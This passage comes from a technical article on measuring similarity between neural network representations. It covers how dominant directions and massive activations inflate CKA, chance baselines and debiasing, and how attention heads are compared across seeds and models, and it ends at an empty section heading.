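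$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_{x\in S}[x]\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x\rVert^2\right]}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the fraction of inputs in $S$ and $x$ and the variances $\lambda_i$ belong to the original layer. The expression under the root is the participation ratio, an effective number of directions. It is 10 for ten equal directions, but only 1.2 for either component in the opening example.

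The formula holds because, once the group is far enough away, nearly all of the copy's variance lies along one direction, which only separates inputs in $S$ from the rest. CKA then depends on how strongly the original layer separates the same two groups. If $S$ is one input out of 10,000, the first factor is about 0.0001. If that input has typical length and the original layer has 100 effective directions, the limit is 0.001, even though the other 9,999 inputs have not moved.

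Davari and colleagues tested this on a small image network trained on CIFAR-10. They moved a subset of the last hidden layer's activations in a direction that did not cross class boundaries. CKA between the original and moved activations dropped to almost 0, though one linear classifier could still classify both with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activation for a single image out of 10,000 also lowered CKA sharply, but it had to be moved much farther.

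They also retrained the network to produce whatever CKA scores they chose between its layers while keeping its outputs nearly the same. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when they made all the layers look alike, and to 85.4% when they made them look as different as possible. They could also make the table of scores resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot. In the version whose layers all looked alike, part of one class had moved away from the other images, much as in the theorem, although the procedure did not require this.

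These networks were constructed deliberately, and Davari and colleagues say such changes need not occur in many applications. But they also cite a naturally occurring case in large image networks, where a few dominant images caused the high CKA between late layers.

Strong noise in one network has a similar effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) adds such noise to one of two identical sets of activations and finds that CKA is then at most about $\sqrt{k/P}$, where $k$ is the number of original directions and $P$ is the number of inputs. With 10 directions and 10,000 inputs, this limit is about 0.03.

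### Very large activations in language models

In many language models, the variance is at least as uneven as in the opening example. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes how massive activations arise in models such as Llama and Qwen. One or two early layers, usually MLP layers, write enormous values into a few coordinates of the residual stream, but only at a few tokens. These values are nearly the same for any input text. They stay in the stream through the middle layers, and late layers cancel them by adding the opposite values.

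Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that one token with a very long vector is enough to create a dominant direction. Each row of an activation matrix is a token's vector, and the matrix's largest squared singular value is at least the squared length of its longest row. In the six models they plotted, the vector of the beginning-of-text token grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If that vector is 1,000 times as long as each of the other 999, it accounts for 99.9% of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. When they removed the first MLP layer's contribution to that token in LLaMA3 8B, the dominant direction did not form.

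This could badly distort a comparison between seeds. Suppose two networks process many texts of 1,000 tokens, and both give the first token a vector 1,000 times as long as the rest. CKA would be above 0.999 even if their activations were unrelated on all the other tokens. Centring doesn't help, because first tokens make up only a thousandth of the rows and barely shift the mean. Neuron matching has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since two neurons that fire very strongly on first tokens correlate highly whatever they do elsewhere.

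The effect varies across models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that one or two components account for 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with large activations there, such as GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B needed hundreds of components at every depth. The Llama-3-8B result seems to conflict with that of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, perhaps because the two studies recorded different tokens.

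A single attention head's output should be less dominated by a few directions than the residual stream is. Sun and colleagues found that the values already in the residual stream's dominant coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times larger than what a middle layer adds to them.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to remove the largest directions. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used CKA to compare GPT-2's activations on clean and corrupted text, after deleting the five coordinates with the highest variance. This is reasonable within one model, but the coordinates of the residual stream don't correspond between networks trained from different seeds, so one would have to remove principal components from each network separately.

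In the opening example, removing one direction from each side lowers CKA from 0.999 to 0, which is correct for the nine that remain. But the number of directions to remove is arbitrary, and the new score no longer describes the original data. The CKA between the trimmed and untrimmed versions of the same side is only 0.03. *Geometric Stability* (2026) reports a similar result on real activations. With the top 30 components removed, the activations had a CKA of −0.08 with the originals, after correction for sampling bias.

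Standardising subtracts each coordinate's mean and then divides by its standard deviation. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) recommended it after studying the cosine similarity between words in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In one layer of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for 99.6% of the average similarity between random words. Standardising brought the similarities closer to human judgements of word similarity.

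The drawback of standardising is that the score then depends on the coordinate system. If the shared direction in the opening example lies along one coordinate, standardising shrinks it to the size of the others and CKA falls to 0.10. If it is spread evenly over all ten coordinates, each has a variance of 10.9, so standardising divides them all by the same number and CKA stays at 0.999.

Whitening avoids this problem because it equalises the principal components, wherever they point. It also turns linear CKA into the mean squared canonical correlation, so it brings back CCA's problems with noise and small samples. Harvey and colleagues describe a compromise that replaces each variance $\lambda$ in the CKA formula with

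$$\frac{\lambda}{(1-\alpha)\lambda+\alpha}$$

where $\alpha = 0$ gives full whitening and $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary CKA. In the opening example, the score is 0.30 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.90 at $\alpha = 0.9$. The compromise thus adds a setting that can produce almost any score between the two extremes.

Dropping outlier tokens is the simplest remedy for massive activations, and it leaves the directions unchanged. Removing the first token may not be enough, because delimiters and words such as "and" or "of" can also carry massive activations, as Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) note in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. The comparison also misses any differences between the networks on the dropped tokens.

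Dropping tokens also does not help with coordinates that are large on most inputs. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) found between 4 and 38 of these outlier dimensions in the last layer of each of eight language models. Centring removes their mean but not their variation.

The remaining option is to leave the activations unchanged and report two scores, one that weights directions by variance and one that weights them equally. Davari and colleagues also advise using several measures. In the opening example, a CKA of 0.999 and a mean CCA of 0.10 correctly indicate that the networks share one strong direction and little else. Readers can't tell from these scores whether the unmatched directions are noise or something the network uses, and CCA still needs far more inputs than neurons. But this option discards nothing, so it seems the best default.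 Adding the participation ratio would help readers see when one direction dominates.

### When the dominant direction matters

The dominant direction, which all of these remedies treat as a nuisance, may be what makes the two components alike. Owen and colleagues set massive activations to zero in a range of models and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity rose from 5.13 to 8,977 in LLaMA-2-7B but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. Replacing the massive activations with their average values barely changed perplexity in either model.

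LLaMA-2-7B depends heavily on its massive activations but uses them as constants. Two networks that share them have a mechanism in common, but this is little evidence of how they process different texts. The mechanism also isn't essential, since Sun and colleagues suppressed massive activations by changing a model's design without making it worse at predicting text.

In most of the models that Macocco and colleagues tested, the outlier dimensions in the last layer favour common words such as "the". Setting 36 of these dimensions to zero in Pythia-12B lowered accuracy at predicting the next word from 43.0% to 34.3%, while removing equally many random dimensions never lowered any model's accuracy by more than 0.1%. A high similarity score that comes from outlier dimensions can therefore reflect a function that both networks have. But removing them had almost no effect in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B,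 and Timkey and van Schijndel found that the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity in older models did not dominate those models' predictions.

Low-variance directions can matter just as much as dominant ones. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. The network learned both perfectly and used both in the same way, for a yes-or-no answer. Yet in its last hidden layer, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

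The imbalance distorted the results of RSA, a metric closely related to CKA. RSA rated the network as very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. In another comparison, it rated networks trained on the same hard tasks as less similar to each other than to networks trained on easier tasks. A direction's variance therefore can't tell us whether the direction is important. A much better test is to remove the direction from each network and measure what changes, as Owen and Macocco did.

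## How high a score must be to beat chance

Two attention heads with nothing in common still get a positive CKA, which can be high when there are few inputs. Researchers therefore can't interpret a raw score without the null baseline, which is the score expected of unrelated components. This baseline depends on the measure, the number of inputs, the number of columns, and how many candidates the researcher searched.

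### The chance level of CKA and CCA

Suppose two components have $p$ columns each, and their activation matrices contain independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. CKA compares the tables $K$ and $L$, one for each component, which hold the dot product of every pair of inputs' activations. Off the diagonal, the entries are positive or negative at random, so their products cancel on average. But each diagonal entry is the dot product of an input's activations with themselves, which is a sum of $p$ squares and therefore close to $p$ in both tables. With $n$ inputs, the diagonal products add up to about $np^2$, even though the components are unrelated.

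In the denominator, the squared diagonal entries of one table also add up to about $np^2$. The other entries have a mean square of $p$, and there are about $n^2$ of them, so they add $n^2p$. This gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{np^2}{np^2+n^2p} = \frac{p}{n+p}$$

CCA compares the subspaces spanned by the centred columns of two components. Each subspace has $p$ dimensions and lies in a space with $n-1$ dimensions. The canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces (Bykhovskaya and Gorin, 2024, *Canonical Correlation Analysis*). A subspace that points in a random direction captures on average $p/(n-1)$ of the squared length of any given vector, so the mean squared canonical correlation expected by chance is also $p/(n-1)$. This mean reaches 1 when $p = n-1$.

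| Unrelated components | Inputs | Linear CKA | Mean squared CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads with 64 columns | 100 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Layers with 768 columns | 100 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Heads with 64 columns | 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Layers with 768 columns | 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Some individual canonical correlations reach 1 much sooner than the mean does. Armenta notes that this happens when the two widths add up to more than the number of inputs, because the subspaces then have to intersect. With 100 inputs, two unrelated 64-column heads have at least 29 canonical correlations equal to 1.

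Scores that don't square the correlations have higher chance levels. For the heads on 10,000 inputs, the plain mean canonical correlation and Procrustes similarity both have a chance level of about $0.85\sqrt{p/n}$, or 0.07, more than ten times that of CKA.

Chance also inflates the scores of components that are actually similar. If the true CKA is $c$, the same calculation gives an observed score of about $(nc+p)/(n+p)$. With 768 columns and 100 inputs, a true CKA of 0.25 gives an observed score of 0.91, barely above the 0.88 for unrelated layers. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that for a fixed number of inputs, the observed score in this kind of example approaches 1 as the width grows, whatever the true value.

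Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance level of CKA. The participation ratio, which measures the effective number of directions, replaces $p$. On 100 inputs, ten equal directions give a chance CKA of 0.09. With one direction of variance 100 and nine of variance 1, the participation ratio is 1.2 and the chance CKA is only about 0.01. But the scores scatter more widely around that average, because CKA is then close to a single squared correlation, and about one in twenty unrelated pairs scores above 0.04. An uneven spectrum doesn't lower the chance level of CCA, because whitening gives every direction the same variance.

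### Debiased CKA

Since the diagonal causes the inflation, the standard correction removes it. Debiased CKA sets the diagonals of both tables to zero and then centres them with slightly different divisors:

$$\tilde K_{ij} = K_{ij} - \frac{\sum_l K_{il}}{n-2} - \frac{\sum_k K_{kj}}{n-2} + \frac{\sum_{k,l} K_{kl}}{(n-1)(n-2)} \qquad (i \neq j)$$

The diagonal of $\tilde K$ stays at zero, and the score is again the cosine between the two tables. Unrelated components now score about 0 on average, and individual scores can be slightly negative. The correction changes almost nothing for 64-column heads on 10,000 independent inputs, but it is essential for 768-column layers on 100 inputs.

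*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) shows that uncorrected CKA can be high even when the data being compared are unrelated. The paper compares two image-recognition networks with human brain recordings from fMRI, which tracks blood flow, for 720 images, and from MEG, which tracks magnetic fields, for 1,854 images. Uncorrected CKA rose through the layers of both networks, but this was weak evidence of increasing similarity to the brain, because shuffling the recordings so that each was paired with the wrong image lowered the fMRI scores only slightly and the MEG scores not at all. Replacing the recordings with random numbers also produced high scores.

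Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled and random data. It was also zero for the real MEG data, so the apparent match there had been entirely spurious. For fMRI, a small similarity remained, and it followed a known pattern in which early visual regions match early layers best and later regions match later layers. The uncorrected scores had hidden this pattern, perhaps partly because the regions differ in size. In one participant, the region V1 had 839 measurement points and a face-selective region had 60. If the points were independent, this difference alone would make V1's chance level 2.6 times as high.

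### Recording only some of the neurons

Murphy and colleagues took their result to mean that debiasing also makes CKA insensitive to the number of neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that this holds only when the true similarity is zero. Debiasing corrects for having few inputs. Recording few neurons causes the opposite error, because it makes similar populations look different. If $Q_a$ and $Q_b$ are the numbers of recorded neurons and $\gamma_a$ and $\gamma_b$ the participation ratios of the full populations, debiased CKA is on average about

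$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{true}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{Q_a}{Q_a+\gamma_a-1}\cdot\frac{Q_b}{Q_b+\gamma_b-1}}$$

when every neuron has the same variance. Two perfectly aligned populations with 300 effective directions would score only 0.40 if researchers recorded 200 neurons from each. Chun and colleagues saw the same error in recordings from monkeys: two sets of electrodes in the same brain region should have matched almost perfectly but scored far lower. They derive an estimator that corrects for few neurons as well as few inputs.

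Kang and colleagues trace the loss to individual principal components. When few neurons are available, the components computed from them are mixtures of the population's true components, and the low-variance ones mix first. This can even reverse a ranking. In a constructed example, one model shared the three largest components with a simulated brain, and another shared the next three. The second model had the higher true similarity, but the first scored higher with 30 neurons and 200 inputs. Kang and colleagues can partly correct for this mixing by assuming that the variances follow a power law and using this to estimate the original overlaps. On artificial data, the correction brought the estimate close to the true value of 1 with about 20 neurons.

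This problem is usually avoidable in artificial networks because researchers can record every neuron, or all 64 columns of an attention head. It arises when someone samples a few hundred neurons from a wide layer to save computation.

### Taking the best of many candidates

Matching a component means searching for its best partner, and even the best of many unrelated candidates can look good. The correlation between two unrelated neurons on $n$ independent inputs scatters around 0 with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt n$. The highest of $N$ such correlations is roughly

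$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}}$$

For 144 heads, each summarised by one number per input, and 100 inputs, a score must exceed about 0.3 to beat chance. For the 98,304 neurons of GPT2-medium and 10,000 inputs, the threshold is about 0.05. The number of candidates matters less than the number of inputs because it affects the threshold only through a logarithm.

Tokens from one text are not independent inputs, however. If each text has $m$ tokens, and two tokens from the same text have correlated activations, at $r_u$ for one neuron and $r_v$ for the other, the effective number of inputs is

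$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r_u r_v}$$

A sample of 10,000 tokens might come from 20 texts of 500 tokens each. If each neuron's activations on different tokens from the same text have a correlation of 0.1, the sample is equivalent to about 1,670 independent inputs. The best chance match among 98,304 neurons then rises to 0.12, from 0.05 for independent tokens. If the neurons respond only to a text's topic and stay constant within it, there are just 20 independent inputs. The simple formula fails for so few, but the exact distribution puts the best chance match at about 0.8.

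The universal-neuron study by Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens. Even if these amounted to only 200,000 independent inputs, the best match expected by chance would score only about 0.01. Sampling noise therefore can't explain the study's matches, and its rotated baseline must mostly reflect signals that whole layers share.

Searching over layers inflates scores in the same way. Gröger and colleagues generated pairs of artificial models with unrelated random layers and took the highest CKA between any two layers. It was clearly higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two. Correcting every layer pair separately and then taking the maximum still left some inflation. Their solution is to shuffle the inputs, repeat the entire search, record the winning score, and do this at least 200 times. If $\tau$ is the value that only 5% of the shuffled searches exceed, the calibrated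 score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

which is 0 at or below that value and still 1 for a perfect match.

They then re-examined the claim that image and language models grow more alike as they improve. Across 204 pairs of models and 1,024 captioned images, the correlation between a language model's ability and its best CKA with an image model fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. Much of the apparent increase in CKA came from larger models having more columns and more layers to search. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure that counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours the two models share. The chance level of that measure is 10/1,023 at any width. All 204 pairs still beat chance, so the models have something in common.

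### What each control rules out

Beating a control eliminates only the explanations that the control reproduces.

| Control | How it works | What a higher real score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled inputs | Reorder the rows of one network's activation matrices | Sampling noise and, if the search is repeated, selection |
| Inputs shuffled within positions | Exchange tokens only with tokens at the same position in other texts | A shared response to position alone |
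| Untrained networks | Compare two networks with random weights | Similarity due to the architecture and the inputs |
| Rotated bases | Mix the neurons of one layer by a random rotation | Layers that share information but not individual neurons |
| Permuted components | Pair up components from the matched layers at random | A signal that most components in those layers share |

Shuffling all the inputs is the easiest control to beat. Two networks that share only massive activations on first tokens would beat it with a CKA near 1. Shuffling within positions keeps the first tokens aligned, so the control scores almost as high, which shows that the first tokens account for the similarity. If tokens within a text depend on each other, the control should swap whole texts, because shuffling single tokens destroys the dependence and underestimates the chance level.

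Untrained networks can be truly similar just because they preserve the similarities between their shared inputs. In an example from Chun and colleagues, every neuron computes a random weighted sum of the same inputs, and two large populations of such neurons have a true CKA of 1. Gröger and colleagues also passed shared random inputs through unrelated random networks, but their calibrated CKA stayed at zero. Researchers therefore have to measure the similarity between untrained networks using the architecture and texts of their own study.

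Rotation is a useful baseline for neuron matching but not for CKA or Procrustes similarity, because it leaves those scores unchanged. Comparing the best match with a random pairing is fair only on new inputs, because the best match scores higher by construction on the inputs used to choose it.

### Why thresholds don't transfer

A CKA of 0.45 between two 64-column heads is close to chance on 100 inputs but 70 times the chance level on 10,000. The meaning of a fixed cut-off such as 0.5 therefore depends on the number of inputs, even for one measure and one kind of component.

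Correcting for chance gives different measures a common zero, but the rest of their scales still differ. In Cloos and colleagues' experiments with brain recordings, the score at which a classifier could extract 90% of the task information from the artificial data depended on both the measure and the dataset. For one set of recordings, that score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures.

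Statistical significance can't replace a threshold. With enough inputs, even a very weak similarity beats the shuffled control, so a small p-value shows that some relationship exists but not that it is strong. The most useful comparison is between the real score and controls computed with the same measure, inputs and search procedure.

### A short procedure

1. **Control.** Split the texts into two halves, keeping each text whole. Choose controls for the explanations that seem most likely, including at least shuffled texts and untrained networks, and add rotated bases when matching neurons.
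2. **Debiased score.** On the first half, compute debiased CKA for every pair of heads, or the correlation for every pair of neurons.
3. **Mutual best match.** Keep a pair only if each component is the other's best match. Unrelated components can also form such pairs, so this step alone is not evidence of a match.
4. **Held-out inputs.** Score the chosen pairs again on the second half, which played no part in choosing them, and run the controls on the same half. Testing 144 pairs at the 5% level would produce about seven false matches if all were unrelated. To prevent this, record the highest score among all the pairs in each shuffle, and accept only pairs that exceed this maximum in at least 95% of the shuffles.

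## Comparing attention heads by where they attend

An attention pattern is the easiest part of a head to compare across models. Its rows and columns correspond to tokens, so two patterns need no alignment if both models split text the same way.

Finding the right pair of heads still takes a search, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared heads at the same position in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For a token in a hallucinated passage, one that the source text did not support, it measured how each head divided its attention between the source text and the newly generated text. Across the 1,024 positions, the two models' values had a correlation of only 0.04.

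### Three measures on three tokens

Suppose two heads read the text "The dog barked". One attends mostly to the previous token, and the other attends mostly to the first token, which is an attention sink for many heads. Each cell gives the weights on "The", "dog" and "barked", and the numbers are made up.

| Token that reads | Previous-token head | Sink head |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
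| dog | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 |
| barked | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |

Cosine similarity is the cosine between the two patterns, with each written out as a single list of numbers, as CKA does with its tables. Here the products of matching entries add up to 1.99 and each list's squares add up to 2.48, so the cosine is 1.99/2.48, or 0.80. Pearson correlation is the same calculation after subtracting each list's mean. The correlation is 0.67 over all nine entries, but only 0.50 without the three zeros above the diagonal, which are the same for every head.

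Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Wu, Belinkov and colleagues used on attention patterns, compares the patterns row by row, since each row is a probability distribution. For two rows $p$ and $q$ with average $m = (p+q)/2$, it is

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_s p_s\log_2\frac{p_s}{m_s} + \tfrac12\sum_s q_s\log_2\frac{q_s}{m_s}$$

It ranges from 0 for identical rows to 1 for rows with no overlap.

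| Measure | Whole pattern | Last row only |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Pearson correlation, without masked entries | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (0 = identical) | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The measures also weight rows differently. A row that puts all its attention on one token has a squared length of 1, while a row that spreads its attention evenly over 50 tokens has a squared length of 0.02. Cosine similarity therefore depends mostly on the rows with sharp attention, whereas averaging the Jensen–Shannon divergence counts every row equally.

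### Why unrelated heads score high

The example shows that a high score can be misleading. The two heads follow different rules, but their behaviour can differ only from the third token on, because the first token can attend only to itself and, for the second token, the previous token is the first token.

This effect of the causal mask, which hides later tokens, is largest in short texts. Take two heads that put all their attention on one allowed token, chosen at random in each row. In row $t$ they agree with probability $1/t$, so over $n$ tokens their expected cosine is

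$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n\right)$$

This is 0.46 for 5 tokens, 0.29 for 10 and 0.09 for 50. Without the mask it would be $1/n$, or 0.10 for 10 tokens.

Unrelated heads that spread their attention out have an even higher cosine similarity, because attention weights are never negative and two spread-out patterns therefore always overlap. If each row of the attention pattern divides its attention among the allowed tokens at random, with every division equally likely, two unrelated heads have a cosine similarity of about 0.7 on a 10-token input.

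Attention sinks inflate the score at any length. If two heads both put 80% of their attention on the first token and the other 20% on tokens that never coincide, their cosine similarity in a long text is $0.64/(0.64+0.04)$, or 0.94. Such heads are common. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, classed a head as a first-token head if the first token was its strongest preference and received at least 30 times as much attention as the average other token. This rule covered 43% of the heads in Pythia-160M, 54% in Pythia 1B and 78% in OLMo 1B.

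One remedy is to delete the first column and rescale each row to sum to one, which lowers the cosine in this example from 0.94 to 0. But when a head gives 99% of its attention to the first token, rescaling magnifies the remaining 1% a hundredfold, and that 1% may be noise. Deleting the column also discards how much each token attends to the first token, which may be what two heads have in common. It is safer to compute the score both with and without the first column.

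The choice of control matters too. One control compares a head's pattern on one text with another head's pattern on a different text of the same length. This preserves the mask and the sink, so it shows how much of a score they account for. But two perfect previous-token heads would score 1 even on mismatched texts, because their patterns don't depend on the words. For such heads, a fairer baseline is the score each gets when compared with the other heads in the same layer.

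### When the tokenizers differ

If one model's tokenizer keeps "barking" as one token and another's splits it into "bark" and "ing", the two models' attention patterns have different numbers of rows and columns. The cleanest solution is to choose texts that every tokenizer splits identically. Xu built prompts for three models entirely from words that are single tokens in all of them. This works for artificial sentences but rules out most natural text.

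For natural text, one can merge tokens into words. The attention from a later token to "barking" is the sum of the "bark" and "ing" columns, and the attention from "barking" to earlier words is the average of the two rows. Every row still sums to one. But merging hides where attention goes within a word. When "ing" attends to "bark", the merged pattern shows the word attending to itself, so a previous-token head looks partly like a head that attends to the current word.

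If each token has only one number, such as the total attention it receives, researchers can copy that number to every character in the token. Long tokens then count more than short ones. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) uses this method to compare 67 models with many different tokenizers.

### A stability score for heads across 1,210 models

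The largest test of whether heads recur across seeds is the February 2026 study by Bali and colleagues. They trained GPT-style models with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with and without MLP layers, using either Adam or AdamW as the optimizer. They trained each of these 24 configurations with 50 seeds, and GPT2-small with 5 seeds per optimizer, for a total of 26 configurations and 1,210 models.

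They computed a head's stability on 100 short prompts in four steps:

1. For each prompt, take the cosine similarity between the head's pattern and the pattern of a head in the same layer of another seed.
2. Average over the prompts.
3. Keep the highest average among all the heads in that layer.
4. Average this best score over all the other seeds.

For head $i$ of model $m$, with $N$ seeds and a set $P$ of prompts, the stability is

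$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\ \max_j\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\left(A_i^{m}(p),\,A_j^{n}(p)\right)$$

In models with 8 layers of 8 heads, MLP layers and the Adam optimizer, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose towards the output. Deeper models had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers. In models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the network.

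Bali and colleagues conclude that middle-layer heads are the hardest to reproduce, but another of their results suggests that the stability scores could instead reflect how similar the heads within each layer are. They compared each head with the others in its layer of the same model and found the most similarity in early and late layers and the least in the middle, where stability is also lowest. If all eight heads in layer 1 have nearly the same pattern, each will score close to 1 with any head in layer 1 of another seed, so a high score doesn't identify a counterpart.

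Suppose an early head scores 1.00 with its best candidate and 0.98 with the others on average, while a middle head scores 0.70 and 0.30. The middle head has the clearer counterpart despite its lower stability. Subtracting the other candidates' average from the best score would correct for this, and the dip in stability in the middle layers might then shrink or even reverse.

The third step is semi-matching. It means Bali and colleagues don't need a one-to-one matching, but it lets six near-identical sink heads in one model all score high with a single sink head in another. Taking the maximum also favours layers with more heads, which may partly explain why the gap between layers was somewhat smaller in models with 16 heads per layer than in those with 8.

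Their cross-layer search gives better evidence of real correspondence. When they let a head match any head in any layer, the scores rose only slightly, as expected with more candidates, and most of the best partners were still in the same layer. In an 8-layer model, a randomly chosen partner would be in the same layer only one time in eight. Partners of middle-layer heads were more often in neighbouring layers. This shows that depth corresponds across seeds, but not that each head has its own counterpart.

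### Prompt length and weight decay

Bali and colleagues also cut 20 prompts to lengths between 5 and 50 words. Stability fell sharply with length, which they attribute to more varied interactions between tokens. The causal mask must account for some of the fall, because it makes even unrelated heads look alike on short prompts. For the sharp random heads above, the expected cosine drops from 0.46 at 5 tokens to 0.09 at 50. A stability of 0.70 is therefore stronger evidence on long prompts than on short ones.

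AdamW differs from Adam in applying weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step. Using AdamW raised stability clearly in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLP layers, but only slightly in 2- and 4-layer models with MLP layers. It hardly changed how well the models predicted text. For GPT2-small, the published training settings also give different learning rates (0.00005 for Adam and 0.0001 for AdamW), so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay. The smaller models used the same learning rate with both optimizers.

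The result suggests that labs could make their models' heads more reproducible with almost no extra effort. But weight decay may also raise the score without making any head easier to identify. It shrinks the query and key weights, which makes their dot products smaller and the attention patterns flatter, and flat patterns have high cosine similarity with one another. Comparing the best match's score with the other candidates' scores under each optimizer would show which explanation is right.

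The same doubt applies to the finding that led Bali and colleagues to try AdamW. Within a model, layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. In two-layer models, the correlation between query weight size and stability is calculated from only two points, so it must be 1 or −1, and it shows only whether the layer with larger query weights was more or less stable. It was −1 in seven of the eight two-layer configurations and 1 in the other. The correlations for deeper models were all negative, but they ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. Query weights and stability both vary with depth, which could produce a correlation even if neither affects the other.

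### The residual stream and the ablation test

Different heads can still produce similar results when their outputs are added together, so Bali and colleagues also compared the residual streams of different seeds. They found that the streams were consistently more stable than the heads and suggest that the stream may be a better place to look for universal circuits. However, they scored heads by the cosine of their attention patterns and the stream by CKA with an RBF kernel. These measures have different scales and chance levels, so a CKA of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean more stability than a cosine of 0.7, and a few dominant directions alone could raise the CKA. To show that the stream is more stable, a study would have to apply the same measure to the stream and to the outputs that heads add to it.

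Finally, they removed one head at a time by setting its output to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted the 100 prompts. Within each layer, they correlated this drop in performance with the heads' stability. The correlations were small and noisy but tended to become more negative with depth, meaning that in late layers, removing less stable heads tended to hurt predictions more.

They infer that the most important heads may be the hardest to replicate. But with only eight heads in a layer, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, so the only real evidence is the trend across layers. Attention sinks could also explain that trend, because a head that attends to the first token most of the time looks the same in every seed and contributes little.

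### Models agree about tokens more than about heads

Maiorca and colleagues avoid matching heads altogether. They ask how much attention each token receives and how much each head pays, using a quantity they call marginal attention. For head $h$ and token $s$ in a text of $n$ tokens, it is

$$m_s^{(h)} = \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n} A^{(h)}_{ts}\,\left\lVert W_O^{(h)}v_s\right\rVert$$

where $v_s$ is the head's value vector for the token. The second factor is the length of the vector that the head would write if it read only from that token, so attention to a sink with a tiny value vector counts for little. Adding up $m_s^{(h)}$ over heads gives a profile of the text, with one number per token. Adding it up over tokens gives each head's share of the model's total, which is a profile of the model.

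The 67 models came from 38 families and had 0.27 billion to 117 billion parameters. Maiorca and colleagues compared their token profiles on 850 documents by rank correlation, after removing the average effect of a token's position in the text. On average, a model's profile had a correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the other 66. Pairs of individual models correlated at 0.76, which is lower because a consensus averages out each model's peculiarities. Deleting punctuation and spaces made almost no difference.

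Heads in different models have no natural pairing, so each model's head profile divides its depth into ten bins, and the comparison uses the bins' values. A model's profiles from two halves of a set of 170 documents agreed at 0.99. The table gives the agreement between different models. Its two columns group the pairs slightly differently, so the trends are more comparable than the individual numbers.

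| Models compared | Attention per token | Share per head, in ten depth bins |
|---|---|---|
| A model and one derived from it | 0.94–0.97 | 0.99 |
| Same family | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Same architecture, different lab or family | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Different lab and data (tokens) or different architecture (heads) | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Control: another document (tokens) or shuffled heads (heads) | 0.01 | 0.00 |

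Maiorca and colleagues conclude that attention per token depends on the text, while attention per head depends on the model. The claim about tokens is well supported, and they offer an explanation. They prove that, under some smoothness conditions, two models with similar next-word predictions must also be similar in how strongly each input token influences their outputs. In one small model, this influence correlated with attention per token at 0.64.

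They also measured each token's influence in Mamba and RWKV-4, language models that have no attention heads. These influence scores agreed with the transformers' attention per token about as well as a transformer's own influence scores did. Agreement per token therefore shows which words matter for prediction, and it can be high even if no head in one model has a counterpart in the other.

The correlation of 0.37 for heads is harder to interpret, because binning by depth merges all the heads at a similar depth. It means that models of different architectures distribute their attention over depth in partly similar ways. Two models could score 1 without having any matching heads, or score low even though every head had a counterpart at another depth. The high agreement within a model shows that the profile hardly depends on the choice of documents. This is useful for saving memory, the application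 that Maiorca and colleagues pursue, but it does not show whether models trained from other seeds would have similar profiles.

### Can specific heads be identified across models?

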